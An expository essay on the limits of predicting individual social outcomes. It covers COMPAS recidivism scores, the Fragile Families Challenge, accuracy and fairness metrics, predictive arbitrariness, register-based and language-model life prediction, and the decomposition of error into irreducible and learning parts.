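# Predicting individual social outcomes: the limits of accuracy and of fairness metrics

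## What is being predicted, and what can be arbitrary about it?

Social prediction uses statistical models to estimate what will happen to a particular person. Courts use such models to estimate whether police will arrest a defendant again, lenders to estimate whether a borrower will repay, and child protection agencies to estimate whether a child is at risk of abuse. *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions* (Hardt and Recht, 2021), a machine learning textbook, traces the method back to the astronomer Edmund Halley. In 1693 Halley used records of births and deaths from the city of Breslau to work out the odds that a person of a given age would die within the year, and used those odds to price life annuities. He needed only past frequencies to do this, not a theory of why people die.

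Much of the dispute over social prediction comes from using frequencies in a pool of people to decide individual cases. Those frequencies were enough for a seller of annuities, whose losses on some buyers were offset by gains on others. A defendant kept in jail because of a prediction has no other cases to offset an error.

### From records to a decision

A well-documented example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that many US jurisdictions use when deciding whether to hold a defendant before trial. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* (2016), by the news organisation ProPublica, examined more than 10,000 defendants in Broward County, Florida. Most defendants there answer a COMPAS questionnaire when they enter jail, and the software turns the answers into several scores, including one for the risk of recidivism, or relapse into crime. ProPublica compared the scores with what happened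 over the next two years.

*The origins of unpredictability in life trajectory prediction tasks* (Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues, 2023) defines such a task by its features (whatever the institution records about a person beforehand), a later outcome, and the process that produces the training sample, including the sample's size. For rearrest, the features might be age, past convictions and questionnaire answers, the outcome is an arrest within two years, and the sample consists of earlier defendants whose two years are already over. Events during a defendant's two years, such as a lost job or a death in the family, happen too late to be features.

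The sample belongs in the definition because nobody has data on the whole population. A learning procedure uses one sample of past defendants, and a different sample would have produced a somewhat different model.

The model takes a new defendant's features and returns a risk score, a number between 0 and 1 that estimates the probability of rearrest. (COMPAS reports whole numbers from 1 to 10, but the idea is the same.) To turn the score into a yes or no, someone has to pick a threshold and classify defendants who score at or above it as positive. The right threshold depends on how bad each kind of mistake is, which is a value judgement. For a defendant with score p, a positive classification is a mistake (a false alarm) with probability 1 − p, and a negative one is a mistake (a miss) with probability p. If a false alarm does harm A and a miss does harm B, a positive classification does no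 more expected harm than a negative one when (1 − p) × A ≤ p × B, which rearranges to p ≥ A / (A + B). If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5. Someone who thinks a false alarm is three times as bad as a miss should use 0.75.

Last comes the decision. A judge detains or releases, and may give the classification a lot of weight or none.

Rearrest is also an imperfect measure of crime. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan point out in *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a chapter of their textbook on fairness, that many crimes never lead to an arrest and that police can be selective about whom they arrest. A model of rearrest therefore predicts partly what defendants will do and partly what police will do. The usual measures of accuracy can't separate the two because they treat the recorded outcome as correct.

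### How to score a prediction

Suppose a model classifies 1,000 defendants, and police rearrest 400 of them within two years. The numbers are invented:

| | Rearrested | Not rearrested | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classified positive | 300 | 180 | 480 |
| Classified negative | 100 | 420 | 520 |
| Total | 400 | 600 | 1,000 |

The base rate, the share of the group in which the outcome occurs, is 40%. Accuracy is 72%, since 720 of the 1,000 classifications are right. That is only 12 percentage points better than predicting "no" for everyone, which would be right 60% of the time. The false positive rate, the share of people without a rearrest whom the model classified as positive, is 30% (180 of 600). The false negative rate, the share of rearrested people whom the model missed, is 25% (100 of 400). Lowering the threshold identifies more of the 400 people who were rearrested but also misclassifies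 more of the 600 who were not, so improving one rate usually worsens the other.

Precision is the share of people classified as positive who were rearrested, here 300 of 480, or 62.5%. Recall is the share of rearrested people whom the model classified as positive, here 75%. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × 0.625 × 0.75 / (0.625 + 0.75), or about 0.68.

It isn't always clear which of these measures a headline figure is. ProPublica wrote that the score "correctly predicted an offender's recidivism 61 percent of the time", which reads like accuracy, but the figure is precision. *Machine Bias*, ProPublica's article for general readers, gives it as the share of those deemed likely to reoffend whom police arrested within two years.

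Precision also changes with the base rate, even if the false positive and false negative rates stay the same. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found a mistake in how ProPublica had built its two-year dataset. The recidivism rate in the data was 45.1%, and a simple cutoff by screening date lowers it to 36.2%. The correction changed precision but had little effect on the false positive and false negative rates. If the invented model's false positive rate stays at 30% and its false negative rate at 25%, its precision is 67% in a group with a base rate of 45.1% and 59% in a group with a base rate of 36.2%.

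All these measures depend on the threshold, but AUC and R² use the scores directly. Suppose four defendants have scores of 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, and police rearrest the first and the third.

AUC is the area under the curve that plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the threshold changes. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen rearrested person has a higher score than a randomly chosen person who was not rearrested. The four defendants form four such pairs, and the scores put three of them in the right order, so the AUC is 0.75. Random scores would get 0.5 on average. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan say that typical deployed models have AUCs between 0.7 and 0.8. Hardt and Recht are wary of the measure because very different models can have the same AUC. In their example, two models' curves have equal areas, but when the false positive rate is capped at 10%,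 one model can identify up to 80% of the positives and the other only 50%.

R² compares the model's squared errors with those of a crude baseline that gives everybody the average outcome in the training data:

R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²

Here y is 1 for a rearrest and 0 otherwise, ŷ is the score, and ȳ is the training average. The squared errors for the four defendants are 0.04, 0.36, 0.36 and 0.04, which add up to 0.80. Predicting 0.5 for everybody gives squared errors that add up to 1.00, so R² is 0.20. R² is 1 for perfect prediction and 0 for predictions no better than the average. It can be negative on new data, as Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) explain in *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds…*. They also borrow the idea of skill from weather forecasting, defined as the gain in R² of a complex model over a simple benchmark.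 If a regression on one feature had an R² of 0.15 for these defendants, the complex model's skill would be 0.05.

The same four scores thus give an AUC of 0.75, an R² of 0.20 and, with a threshold of 0.5, an accuracy of 50%. Readers can easily draw wrong conclusions when they compare studies that report different measures.

A model is calibrated if its scores match the observed frequencies. If 200 defendants have a score of 0.3, about 60 of them should be rearrested. Calibration is a fairly weak property. A model that gave the same score of 0.4 to all 1,000 defendants in the example above would be perfectly calibrated, because 40% of them were rearrested, but it would have an AUC of 0.5 and an R² of 0.

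Group fairness metrics compare these same quantities between groups, such as Black and White defendants. Researchers have proposed dozens of these metrics, which Hardt and Recht reduce to essentially three criteria: equal rates of positive classification, equal error rates, and equal outcome frequencies among people with the same score. The second, error-rate parity, can mean equal false positive rates, equal false negative rates, or both. The third holds when the scores are calibrated within every group.

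The COMPAS dispute was about whether error rates should be equal across groups or scores should mean the same thing in each group. ProPublica found that COMPAS labeled Black defendants who did not reoffend as high-risk more often than White defendants who did not reoffend. Northpointe, the company that sells COMPAS, replied that defendants with the same score, such as an 8, reoffend at roughly the same rate in either group. Both statements can be true. If the 1,000 invented defendants are split into two groups of 500, with base rates of 52% and 28%, and each group has a false positive rate of 30% and a false negative rate of 25%, error-rate parity holds exactly. But 195 of the 267 people classified as positive in the first group are rearrested (73%), compared with 105 of 213 in the second (49%), so a positive classification implies a different chance of rearrest in each group. Hardt and Recht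 report that, outside special cases, no two of the three criteria can hold at once.

### Three meanings of "arbitrary"

Writers on social prediction use "arbitrary" in at least three senses, and their arguments go wrong when they switch between senses.

An outcome can be arbitrary in the sense that chance decides it. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan mention crimes that people commit on the spur of the moment when an opportunity arises, which may not be predictable. In the data, this appears as outcome noise, the variation in outcomes among people whose recorded features are identical. Outcome noise doesn't prove that chance decided the outcomes, since those people might differ in something that nobody recorded. Either way, the model gives two defendants with identical features the same score, so if police rearrest one and not the other, one of the two classifications has to be wrong.

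A prediction can be arbitrary because it depends on accidents of training. Nobody has a reason to prefer one random sample of past defendants to another, or one random seed (the number that starts the computer's sequence of random choices) to another. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi, 2025), a review of 80 papers, treats the seed as a clear example of an arbitrary choice, because developers usually learn what it did only after training. Researchers call it predictive multiplicity when about equally accurate models give the same person different predictions. Statisticians have older, related terms for uncertainty. "Aleatoric" uncertainty, from the Latin for dice, comes from chance in the world, and "epistemic" uncertainty comes from what a finite sample leaves unknown.

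In *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023) measure this second kind of arbitrariness by self-consistency. This is the probability that two models from the same training process, trained on different samples, classify a person the same way. If a share q of all retrained models classifies someone as positive, self-consistency is q² + (1 − q)², which can be calculated without knowing the person's true outcome. It is 1 when all the models agree, 0.68 when they split 80 to 20, and 0.5 when they split evenly.

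A decision is arbitrary when no good reason supports it. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan distinguish this from inconsistency, where two identical applicants get different answers because they applied on different days. Their example is a coach who picks a track team by the colour of the runners' sneakers. The rule is arbitrary even if the coach applies it without exception. Automation reduces inconsistency, since a fixed model normally returns the same score for the same features, but it doesn't prevent decisions made for bad reasons. Suppose the slower runners in one pool happen to prefer red sneakers. A rule against red sneakers fits that pool but fails in the next, because the link between sneaker colour and speed was a coincidence.

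A single prediction can also be arbitrary. Some training methods add random noise to protect the privacy of the people in the data. *Arbitrary Decisions are a Hidden Cost of Differentially Private Training* (2023) argues that when a prediction varies greatly with that noise, a decision based on it loses its justification, because it depends on the randomness in training rather than on relevant facts about the person. A. Feder Cooper's doctoral thesis, *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024), notes that law and policy often treat "predictable" and "arbitrary" as opposites, although both can be true at different levels of abstraction. For example, a deployed model's output for a given defendant is entirely predictable, but it may still be an accident that the court has this model rather than another from the same training process.

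### Noise without instability, and instability without noise

Chance in the outcome and instability in the model are separate problems, and two invented towns show how far apart they can be.

In the first town, every defendant has a 60% chance of rearrest, and no recorded feature distinguishes one defendant from another. An analyst trains a model on 10,000 past records. The rearrest rate in the sample will almost always be within a point or two of 60%, well above the 0.5 threshold, so the model classifies everyone as positive however often the analyst draws a new sample and retrains it. Self-consistency is 1, but 40% of the predictions are wrong.

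In this town, the false positive rate is 100%, the false negative rate is 0, R² is 0, and F1 is fairly high at 0.75. The scores are calibrated. The model satisfies error-rate parity and the other two fairness criteria for any two groups, even though it contains no information that separates one defendant from another.

In the second town, police rearrest every defendant under 30 and nobody else, but the analyst doesn't know this and has only four records. The learning procedure puts its cutoff halfway between the oldest rearrested person and the youngest person without a rearrest. If the rearrested defendants in the sample are 20 and 24 and the others are 36 and 45, the cutoff is 30. If the rearrested defendants are 19 and 22 and the others are 31 and 50, the cutoff is 26.5. Each model fits its own sample perfectly. For a defendant aged 28, the first model predicts rearrest and the second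 doesn't, even though rearrest is certain at that age.

More records would not help in the first town, where only a new, informative feature could reduce the error, if one exists. In the second town, more records would bring the cutoffs closer to 30 until they almost agreed. Lundberg and colleagues call the first town's kind of error irreducible error and the second's learning error.

In practice the two problems worsen each other. If the chance of rearrest in the first town were 51% and the sample had only 100 records, about 38% of samples would show a frequency below one half and produce a "no" for everybody, while the rest would produce a "yes". Two retrained models would agree only about 53% of the time. Noisy outcomes cause the instability here, and the small sample and a threshold close to 51% contribute to it.

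Real data fall somewhere between these cases. Cooper and colleagues retrained models on resampled records, including the Broward County data, and found that for many people the models split almost evenly between one classification and the other. They conclude that arbitrariness is so widespread that, even for methods that do well on accuracy and fairness, it is "arguably unreasonable to assign these metrics much value in practice". If they are right, their finding weakens most of the evidence people use to argue for or against social predictions.

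They also take their results to signal severe limits to prediction in social settings, but self-consistency alone is not enough to support that conclusion. Self-consistency measures disagreement between models. In the second town, the models disagree because the sample is tiny, even though there is no limit to prediction. A test of self-consistency would also fail to detect the severe limit in the first town. The conclusion therefore also depends on evidence about how well anyone can predict people's lives with good data and the best available methods.

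## How accurately can a person's life outcomes be predicted?

In 2017, researchers at Princeton University ran a competition, the Fragile Families Challenge, to measure how accurately life outcomes can be predicted. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) reports the results. The data came from a study that follows thousands of children born in large US cities around the year 2000, many of them to unmarried parents. Interviewers questioned the parents, and later also teachers and the children. They also tested the children and made notes on their homes. By 2017 the study had data up to age 15, but outside researchers had seen only the data up to age 9. The organisers could therefore ask every entrant to predict the same age-15 outcomes from the earlier data, while withholding the answers.

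Each team received 12,942 variables about each of 4,242 families, covering the years from the child's birth to age 9, plus six outcomes at age 15 for half the families. The task was to predict those outcomes for the rest. The outcomes were the child's grade point average (GPA), the child's grit (roughly, perseverance), eviction, material hardship (such as hunger or trouble paying bills), and whether the child's main caregiver had lost a job in a layoff or had taken part in job training. Teams could use any method, and 160 made valid submissions.

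None of them predicted well. Material hardship and GPA were the most predictable, with a best R² of about 0.2. For each of the other four, the best was about 0.05. *Structured Inequality, Uncertain Lifespans* (Breen and Seltzer, 2026) quotes 0.23 for hardship and 0.03 for layoffs. An R² of 0.2 means that the typical error (the square root of the mean squared error) is 11% smaller than if one predicted the average for everybody. With an R² of 0.05, it is 2.5% smaller.

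The organisers also compared the submissions with a simple regression on four variables that an expert had picked: the mother's race or ethnicity, marital status and education when the child was born, and the outcome itself, or something close to it, at age 9. The best submissions were only slightly better than this regression, and many were worse. The regression is a fairly strong benchmark because it includes an earlier measurement of the outcome. Still, the other 12,938 variables added little to the accuracy of any submission.

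The errors depended more on the family than on the method. The teams all predicted many of the families accurately and missed the same few, such as those of children with unusually high or low GPAs. For eviction, layoffs and job training, errors were small for families that didn't experience the event and large for those that did.

Salganik and colleagues note that the submissions predicted each other much better than they predicted the actual outcomes. This is less striking than it sounds, because weak predictions all stay close to the average and therefore to each other. If two calibrated models each have an R² of 0.2 and their predictions are uncorrelated, the mean squared difference between their predictions is only 0.4 times the variance of the outcome, while each model's mean squared error is 0.8 times the variance. Averaging these two models would raise R² from 0.2 to 0.3, but combining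 the actual submissions barely helped. That is better evidence that the teams had all found much the same information.

So the Challenge looks more like the invented town where retrained models agreed but were often wrong than the one where they disagreed because they had too few records. Model arbitrariness is still possible, because two teams could give a family similar scores of 0.48 and 0.52, and a threshold of 0.5 would put the family in different classes. The models' low accuracy also doesn't prove that the outcomes are unpredictable. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2026) argue in *The Benchmarking Epistemology* that this conclusion is valid only if one can rule out other explanations, such as too few families or missing features.

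### From six outcomes to 484

The organisers chose only six outcomes and might have picked ones that were hard to predict. In October 2026, Cantrell and colleagues reported results for 484 outcomes from the same study, again using data from birth to age 9 to predict outcomes at age 15. They started with everything in the study's main data file for age 15 and dropped what they couldn't sensibly compare, such as questions that only some families had to answer. The remaining outcomes range from household income and school suspensions to how many school days the child eats breakfast.

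An automated search replaced the 160 teams. For each outcome, it combined two ways of rescaling the data, ten ways of selecting between 1 and 50 features from more than 15,000, and 17 types of model, from simple regressions to neural networks. With different settings for each type of model, this came to as many as 15,160 models per outcome.

When researchers try so many models, the one that scores highest on a given set of families does so partly by luck, so its score on those families is too high. Cantrell and colleagues avoided this problem with nested cross-validation. They divided the families into five parts and set one aside. They split the remaining families into five parts again and used these to train the models and choose a winner. They then scored the winner on the part they had set aside, and repeated this until each of the original five parts had served as the test. The Challenge,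 by contrast, chose its winners and scored them on the same families, which Salganik and colleagues acknowledge made the winning scores slightly too high.

The median R² was 0.03, which means the typical error was about 1.5% smaller than from predicting the average for everyone. For 31% of the outcomes, R² was zero or negative, so the chosen model did no better than predicting the average.

Skill, the gain over a benchmark, was also very low, with a median of 0.01. The benchmark was a regression on the single feature with the strongest linear association with the outcome, chosen without expert input. A complex method should easily beat such a weak benchmark. Even in the most predictable tenth of outcomes, where the median R² was 0.35, median skill was only 0.06. For 31% of all outcomes, the benchmark did better than the model the search selected. The search had the one-feature regression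 among its candidates, but in a small sample it sometimes picked the wrong model.

Some outcomes were much more predictable than the median:

| Outcome at age 15 | R² of the complex procedure | R² with one feature | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caregiver married to the child's other biological parent | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.05 |
| Height | 0.62 | 0.33 | 0.29 |
| Body mass index | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.01 |
| Household income | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.00 |
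| Ever suspended or expelled | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| GPA | 0.17 | 0.07 | 0.10 |

Household income is fairly predictable, but a single feature predicts it as well as the whole search does. Complex models predicted height much better than the best single feature, but that feature, the child's sex, was a weak benchmark. When Cantrell and colleagues added the child's height percentile at age 9 to the simple model, its R² rose to 0.62 and the complex models' advantage disappeared.

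GPA is a more interesting exception because the complex procedure more than doubled R². But the reduction in typical error, compared with predicting the average, went from about 4% to about 9%, and an expert's choice of two or three features might have closed part of that gap too.

The median of 0.03 needs careful interpretation because it covers questionnaire items, most of which no agency would want to predict. The sample is also small, and a larger one might reduce learning error. Cantrell and colleagues worked with 2,121 families, of whom about 1,700 at most were available for training at any one time, and kept the other half of the data for a final check. They predicted outcomes six years ahead, while many social service agencies predict only weeks or months ahead. Their search used standard methods and left out tabular foundation models such as TabPFN, which are neural networks trained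 in advance on many prediction tasks so that they need little tuning on a new table of data. Cantrell and colleagues say that how well such models would predict these outcomes is an open question.

However, the automated search did about as well as the Challenge's winners on the five outcomes that both projects predicted, so its models were probably not much worse than what skilled people would have built by hand. The test was easier than real use in one respect, because the training and test families belonged to the same cohort and answered in the same years. An agency has to apply a model of past cases to later ones, when the patterns may have changed.

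### How long people live

Lifespan has been hard to predict even with a large sample. Breen and Seltzer linked the 1940 US census to death records for more than 121,000 men born in 1910 who died between 1975 and 2005. They predicted each man's age at death from features recorded when he was 29 or 30, including education, income, race, occupation and marital status. Men with college degrees lived nearly three years longer on average than men with only elementary schooling. Yet the best model, which combined several machine learning algorithms, had an R² of 0.013. Most of its predictions fell between 76 and 82, while the men died at ages from 64 to 95.

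Two groups can differ by three years in average lifespan even when group membership explains very little of the variance in individual lifespans (a tiny R²). Suppose the groups are of equal size and lifespans within each have a standard deviation of eight years. Each group's average is 1.5 years from the overall average, so group membership explains 1.5² / (1.5² + 8²) of the variance, or about 3%.

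Breen and Seltzer's model hardly improved on the weakest possible benchmark, which is to predict the average age at death for every man. But its features were recorded more than three decades before the first of the men died, and they didn't include health or smoking. The result is strong evidence that a young man's social position is a poor predictor of his lifespan, but much weaker evidence about how well a doctor could predict it.

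In *The limits of predicting individual-level longevity*, Badolato, Decter-Frain and colleagues (2026) compared 12 statistical and machine learning models using richer data, with more than 150 features from a long-running US survey of older people, including habits, health history and finances. The models were fairly good at ranking people by their risk of death, but they left most of the variation in lifespan unexplained. Machine learning was about as accurate as the traditional statistical models. Because those models are a strong benchmark, this result is stronger evidence against complex methods than a small improvement over predicting the average for everyone would be.

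A model can rank people well by their risk of death and still fail to predict how long they will live. The likely reason is that, in a sample of mixed ages, a model can put most pairs in the right order just by ranking 85-year-olds as more likely to die soon than 55-year-olds. To remove this advantage, Breen and Seltzer studied men born in a single year.

Badolato and colleagues also found that accuracy was lower for men, for non-Hispanic Black people and for people with little education. People in these groups predicted their own lifespans less accurately too.

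### Registers and language models

The best-known challenge to this pessimism is life2vec, a model that Savcisens, Eliassi-Rad and colleagues described in *Using Sequences of Life-events to Predict Human Lives* (2023; journal version 2024). They treated a life as a sequence of events, such as a diagnosis, a new job or a change in salary, and trained a transformer (the type of neural network behind language models) on Danish registers for 2008 to 2015. One task was to predict which people aged 55 or younger would die within the next four years. Savcisens and colleagues contrast their results with the Fragile Families Challenge and conclude that accurate individual predictions are possible with sufficiently detailed data.

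On a measure of accuracy where predicting survival for everyone scores 0.5, life2vec scored 0.788. That is far above two weak benchmarks, logistic regression (0.639) and the life tables that actuaries traditionally use (0.555), but only one percentage point above an older type of neural network for sequences (0.778). The paper's headline improvement of 11% comes from a different measure, a correlation between predictions and outcomes, on which life2vec scored 0.41 and the older network 0.37. Life2vec's F1 was 0.44, which means that it missed more than half of the deaths, or that more than half of the deaths it predicted were false alarms, or both.

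Still, the neural networks clearly beat logistic regression here, which complex models mostly failed to do in the survey data. Cantrell and colleagues suggest that flexible methods might do better on registers because registers cover far more people and hold raw administrative records, whereas survey designers have already turned much of what matters into usable variables.

A Swedish study used a stronger simple benchmark. Stark, Sopasakis and colleagues (2025), in *Using Text-Based Life Trajectories from Swedish Register Data to Predict Residential Mobility*, turned the records of 6.9 million people into short texts and predicted who would move to another municipality between 2013 and 2017, as 13.6% did. A logistic regression on weighted counts of words and word pairs had an accuracy of 73.2%, averaging the rates for movers and non-movers, and so did a small pretrained language model. The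 language model was modestly better at ranking likely movers near the top. Its precision, averaged over all levels of recall, was 0.467, compared with 0.409 for the regression and 0.136 for random guessing. More data would probably not have changed the gap between them much, since in preliminary tests performance stopped improving before the training sample reached 500,000 people.

Larger language models may have an advantage when samples are small, because they already contain a lot of information about jobs, schools and illnesses. Liu, Xi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *LifeSentence* by fine-tuning a language model with 24 billion parameters on a German household survey of about 65,000 people. Given a person's history up to some point, the model predicted which of 20 types of event came next, such as a marriage, a job change or a diagnosis, and how old the person was when it happened.

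LifeSentence predicted the type of event correctly 61.6% of the time, a small gain over XGBoost's 58.2%. XGBoost is a widely used method that combines many decision trees, and it is a strong benchmark for tables of data. LifeSentence got both the type and the age right 35.3% of the time, compared with 15.0% for XGBoost. That is 2.4 times the XGBoost figure, although the abstract reports a threefold improvement over the best baselines.

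The benchmark is also weak on timing. The XGBoost baseline predicted age with a separate regression, which estimates the average and ignores which event the other half of the model predicted. If the next event usually comes within a year but occasionally takes ten, the average will differ from the most common wait. The neural baselines received only the type of each event and the person's age, sex and year of birth, while the language model also had the names of occupations, qualifications and illnesses. So it is hard to say how much of the gain comes from the language model and how much from the extra information.

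Some of the events are also predictable for uninteresting reasons. The end of military service almost always follows its start, and the researchers filled in retirement at 67 for anyone with no earlier retirement on record. Liu and colleagues add that LifeSentence gives no calibrated estimate of uncertainty. It produces one future per person, but a court or agency would need a probability to set a threshold. Satish and colleagues' study of language models for predicting life outcomes was still under review in October 2026.

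### Rearrest

Simple benchmarks have also done well against the tools that courts use. In *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism* (2018), Dressel and Farid recruited 400 people online and had each judge 50 defendants from the Broward County data, based on short descriptions. As a group, the participants were right about two thirds of the time, roughly as accurate as COMPAS. A regression on just two features, age and number of past convictions, did about as well.

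Lin and colleagues replied in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* (2020). They got nearly the same result when they repeated the experiment under similar conditions, but algorithms beat people on three other datasets. The gap was especially large when participants were no longer told after each case whether they had been right, feedback that judges rarely get either. The reply weakens the claim that untrained people can match an algorithm, but it does less to weaken the claim that a simple algorithm can match a complex one.

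More recent figures support the same conclusion. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026) reports an AUC of 0.72 for a regression on age and number of prior adult crimes, tested on 1,000 of the Broward County defendants. *Man and machine* (2026), an article on artificial intelligence in judicial decisions, cites a review of six pretrial tools, including COMPAS, with AUCs between 0.64 and 0.73. A review of sentencing tools found AUCs from 0.57 to 0.75 in its larger studies. The comparison is rough because the populations differ, but the two-feature model is near the top of both ranges.

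At an AUC of about 0.7, how often a "high-risk" label is right depends heavily on how common the outcome is. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026), a paper on predicting rare violence, estimates that the label is right about 70% of the time if half the people have the outcome, 25% of the time if a tenth do, and 10% of the time if 3% do. A court that knows only the AUC therefore can't tell how often the label is right.

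Predictions for people at the top of a ranking can be much more accurate than predictions are on average. *Breaking the Cycle of Incarceration With Targeted Mental Health Outreach* (2025) describes a model that ranks people by their risk of a new jail booking, so that a mental health team can contact 100 of them a month. In the final year of test data, 82 of the 100 people with the highest scores went to jail within a year. This precision does not by itself show that the model improves on simpler methods, since a list of the people with the most recent bookings might do nearly as well.

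A model with a low R² can still usefully rank people by risk. Suppose 60 of 1,000 families will face eviction, and a model flags 100 families, including 20 of those 60. The risk is 20% among the flagged families and 4.4% among the other 900. The flagged families are more than four times as likely to face eviction, although R² is only about 0.04 and 80 of them will not face it.

### What makes an outcome easier to predict

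Stable characteristics are easier to predict. In the study by Cantrell and colleagues, the median R² for measures of height and weight was 0.49, far higher than for almost every other topic. Outcomes that concerned only a parent had a median of 0.11, compared with 0.02 for those that concerned only the child, perhaps because adults' lives change less between interviews. Breen and Seltzer cite a study that reached an R² of 0.5 for socioeconomic status in midlife. These tendencies have many exceptions: a randomly chosen parent outcome is more predictable than a randomly chosen child outcome only 72% of the time.

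Composite outcomes also tend to be easier to predict than single ones, because accidents that affect one item partly cancel out in the average. Cantrell and colleagues found a median R² of 0.06 for scales that combine several questions and 0.02 for other outcomes. The gain could in principle be much larger. If 11 items share the same predictable part, each has an R² of 0.02, and the errors are independent, their average has an R² of 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.98/11), or 0.18. But errors in real lives are often not independent. A parent who unexpectedly loses a job may fall behind on the rent, the electricity bill and the food shopping, and the errors in predicting these three items then don't cancel out when they are averaged.

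Outcomes are probably easier to predict over short horizons, which leave less time for unexpected events. The jail bookings fit this explanation, but they also differ from the Fragile Families outcomes in almost every other way. None of these studies varies the horizon while holding everything else fixed, and Cantrell and colleagues leave measuring how fast accuracy falls with time to further research.

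An earlier measurement of the same outcome may help prediction the most. It explains the success of the two-feature model of height and probably much of the success of the one-feature models of weight and income. But this accuracy comes from outcomes staying the same, so it is least useful when something is about to change. A model can do well on parents' marriages mainly by predicting that couples who were married when the child was 9 will still be married when the child is 15. An agency that wants to help before a family breaks up needs to know which married couples will separate, and an R² of 0.63 across all families doesn't show how well the model can predict that. Evictions and layoffs are also changes, and the best of 160 teams predicted them with an R² of about 0.05.

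## Is the remaining error in the world, or in our data and methods?

The teams in the Fragile Families Challenge predicted evictions and layoffs poorly, perhaps because chance determines who loses a home or a job, because the interviewers never asked about the things that mattered, or because the teams made poor use of the answers. An agency that wants better predictions needs to know which explanation is right, since a better algorithm helps only in the last case.

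### Splitting the error in two

The appendix to the 2023 working paper by Lundberg and colleagues proves that expected squared error is the sum of irreducible error and learning error. Let Y be a new person's outcome, X the person's recorded features, and f(X) the prediction of a model trained on some sample. Let m(X), usually written E[Y | X], be the average outcome among everyone in the population with the same features. For a yes-or-no outcome, it is the share of those people in whom the outcome occurs. The prediction misses by

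Y − f(X) = [Y − m(X)] + [m(X) − f(X)]

The first bracket is the distance between this person's outcome and the average for people who look identical in the data. The second is the distance between that average and the prediction. Squaring the sum gives the square of each bracket plus twice their product, and the product is zero on average. For a given X and a given training sample, the second bracket is a fixed number, while the first averages to zero because m(X) is the average of Y. (This holds only for people outside the training sample, whose outcomes had no influence on f.) That leaves

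E[(Y − f(X))²] = E[Var(Y | X)] + E[(f(X) − m(X))²]

The first term on the right is the irreducible error, the variance of outcomes among people with identical features, averaged over the population. It doesn't contain f, so a better method can't change it. The second term is the learning error.

Learning error includes both the scatter of retrained models around their average and the distance between that average and m(X). Only the scatter is model arbitrariness, meaning that a person's prediction depends on which sample the developers drew. For example, if the true relationship is a curve and every model is a straight line, models trained on large samples will agree closely but will all be wrong in the same places.

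### What a perfect model would score

Suppose half of a population has a risk of 0.1 and the other half a risk of 0.5, and a model predicts each person's risk exactly, so its learning error is zero. A yes-or-no outcome with probability p has variance p(1 − p), so the irreducible error is 0.09 in the low-risk half, 0.25 in the high-risk half and 0.17 overall. Predicting the base rate of 0.3 for everybody gives a mean squared error of 0.3 × 0.7, or 0.21. The perfect model's R² is therefore 1 − 0.17/0.21, or about 0.19.

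Its AUC is also modest. Of 1,000 people, the high-risk half has 250 with the outcome and 250 without, and the low-risk half has 50 with it and 450 without. Pairing each of the 300 people who have the outcome with each of the 700 who don't gives 210,000 pairs. The scores put 112,500 pairs in the right order and 12,500 in the wrong order. The other 85,000 are ties, which count as half, so the AUC is 155,000/210,000, or about 0.74. With a threshold of 0.5, accuracy is 70%, the same as predicting "no" for everybody.

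An AUC of 0.74 is near the top of the range for the court tools described above, and the best model of GPA in the Challenge had an R² of 0.19. So a modest score doesn't by itself show that a model is bad, but a careless model of a much more predictable outcome could get the same score.

Some learning errors affect only some measures. If the model gave the two halves scores of 0.2 and 0.4, learning error would be 0.01 and R² would fall to 0.14. The AUC would stay at 0.74 because the order of the scores wouldn't change. But with a threshold of 0.5, the model would no longer classify anybody as positive.

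### The families behind the worst predictions

*The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks* (Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues, 2024), the published version of the working paper, used interviews with families from the Challenge to find out where the errors in predicting GPA came from. Sixteen researchers held 114 interviews with 73 people in 40 families. They picked many children whose grades at 15 were much better or much worse than the Challenge's best model had predicted, and some whose grades were close to the prediction. The lead interviewer didn't know the child's grades or the prediction, but a second researcher knew both and asked follow-up questions at the end.

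Three sources of irreducible error emerged from the interviews. The first is events that happen after the features are measured. Bella's parents had both finished high school, married soon after her birth and had steady jobs. Some time after she turned 9, her father died unexpectedly and her mother became depressed. Bella began to struggle at school and eventually dropped out.

Charles's setback was much smaller. He attended an online school, usually from the family dining room, where his parents could watch him. During the one term when the study measured grades, he did his schoolwork in the basement and often played video games. The model had predicted a GPA of 3.15, and he reported 1.75. His mother then stopped him from working in the basement, and his grades recovered.

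The second source of error is facts the study could have recorded but didn't. When Lola was small, her mother was involved in illegal activities, and an elderly neighbour got Lola ready for school every morning. Her grandparents provided health insurance and an address in a better school district. Her predicted GPA was 3.04, but her actual GPA was 3.75. A measure of these relationships might have made the prediction more accurate.

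The third source of error is coarse measurement. At age 9, Hennessey was asked how close she felt to her mother and chose "not very close", the lowest of four options. In the interview, she described physical fights and said her mother sometimes threw her out of the house or called the police. In the data, she looked the same as children whose relationship with their mother was merely distant. Her predicted GPA was 2.71, and her actual GPA was 1.25.

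These stories are plausible, but they can't show how much of the error comes from each source. The team chose many of the cases because their predictions were among the worst, and people looking back on their lives can usually find a cause for what happened. Another girl in the study may have lost her father and kept up her grades. Lundberg and colleagues therefore say only that such events may have caused the unexpected outcomes.

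I find their negative result more informative.

The factors that mattered differed from family to family, so the interviews didn't produce a short list of extra questions that would have made the predictions much better. For example, a wealthy family from another state mentored one boy, and a landlord built a home gym in the basement for another.

A survey could ask about mentors and landlords. Those features would reduce irreducible error but might increase learning error, because each one makes learning harder. Even if an expert cut the Challenge's 12,942 features to 1,000 and allowed only a simple model in which features act alone or in pairs, the model would have 500,500 parameters to estimate from 2,121 families.

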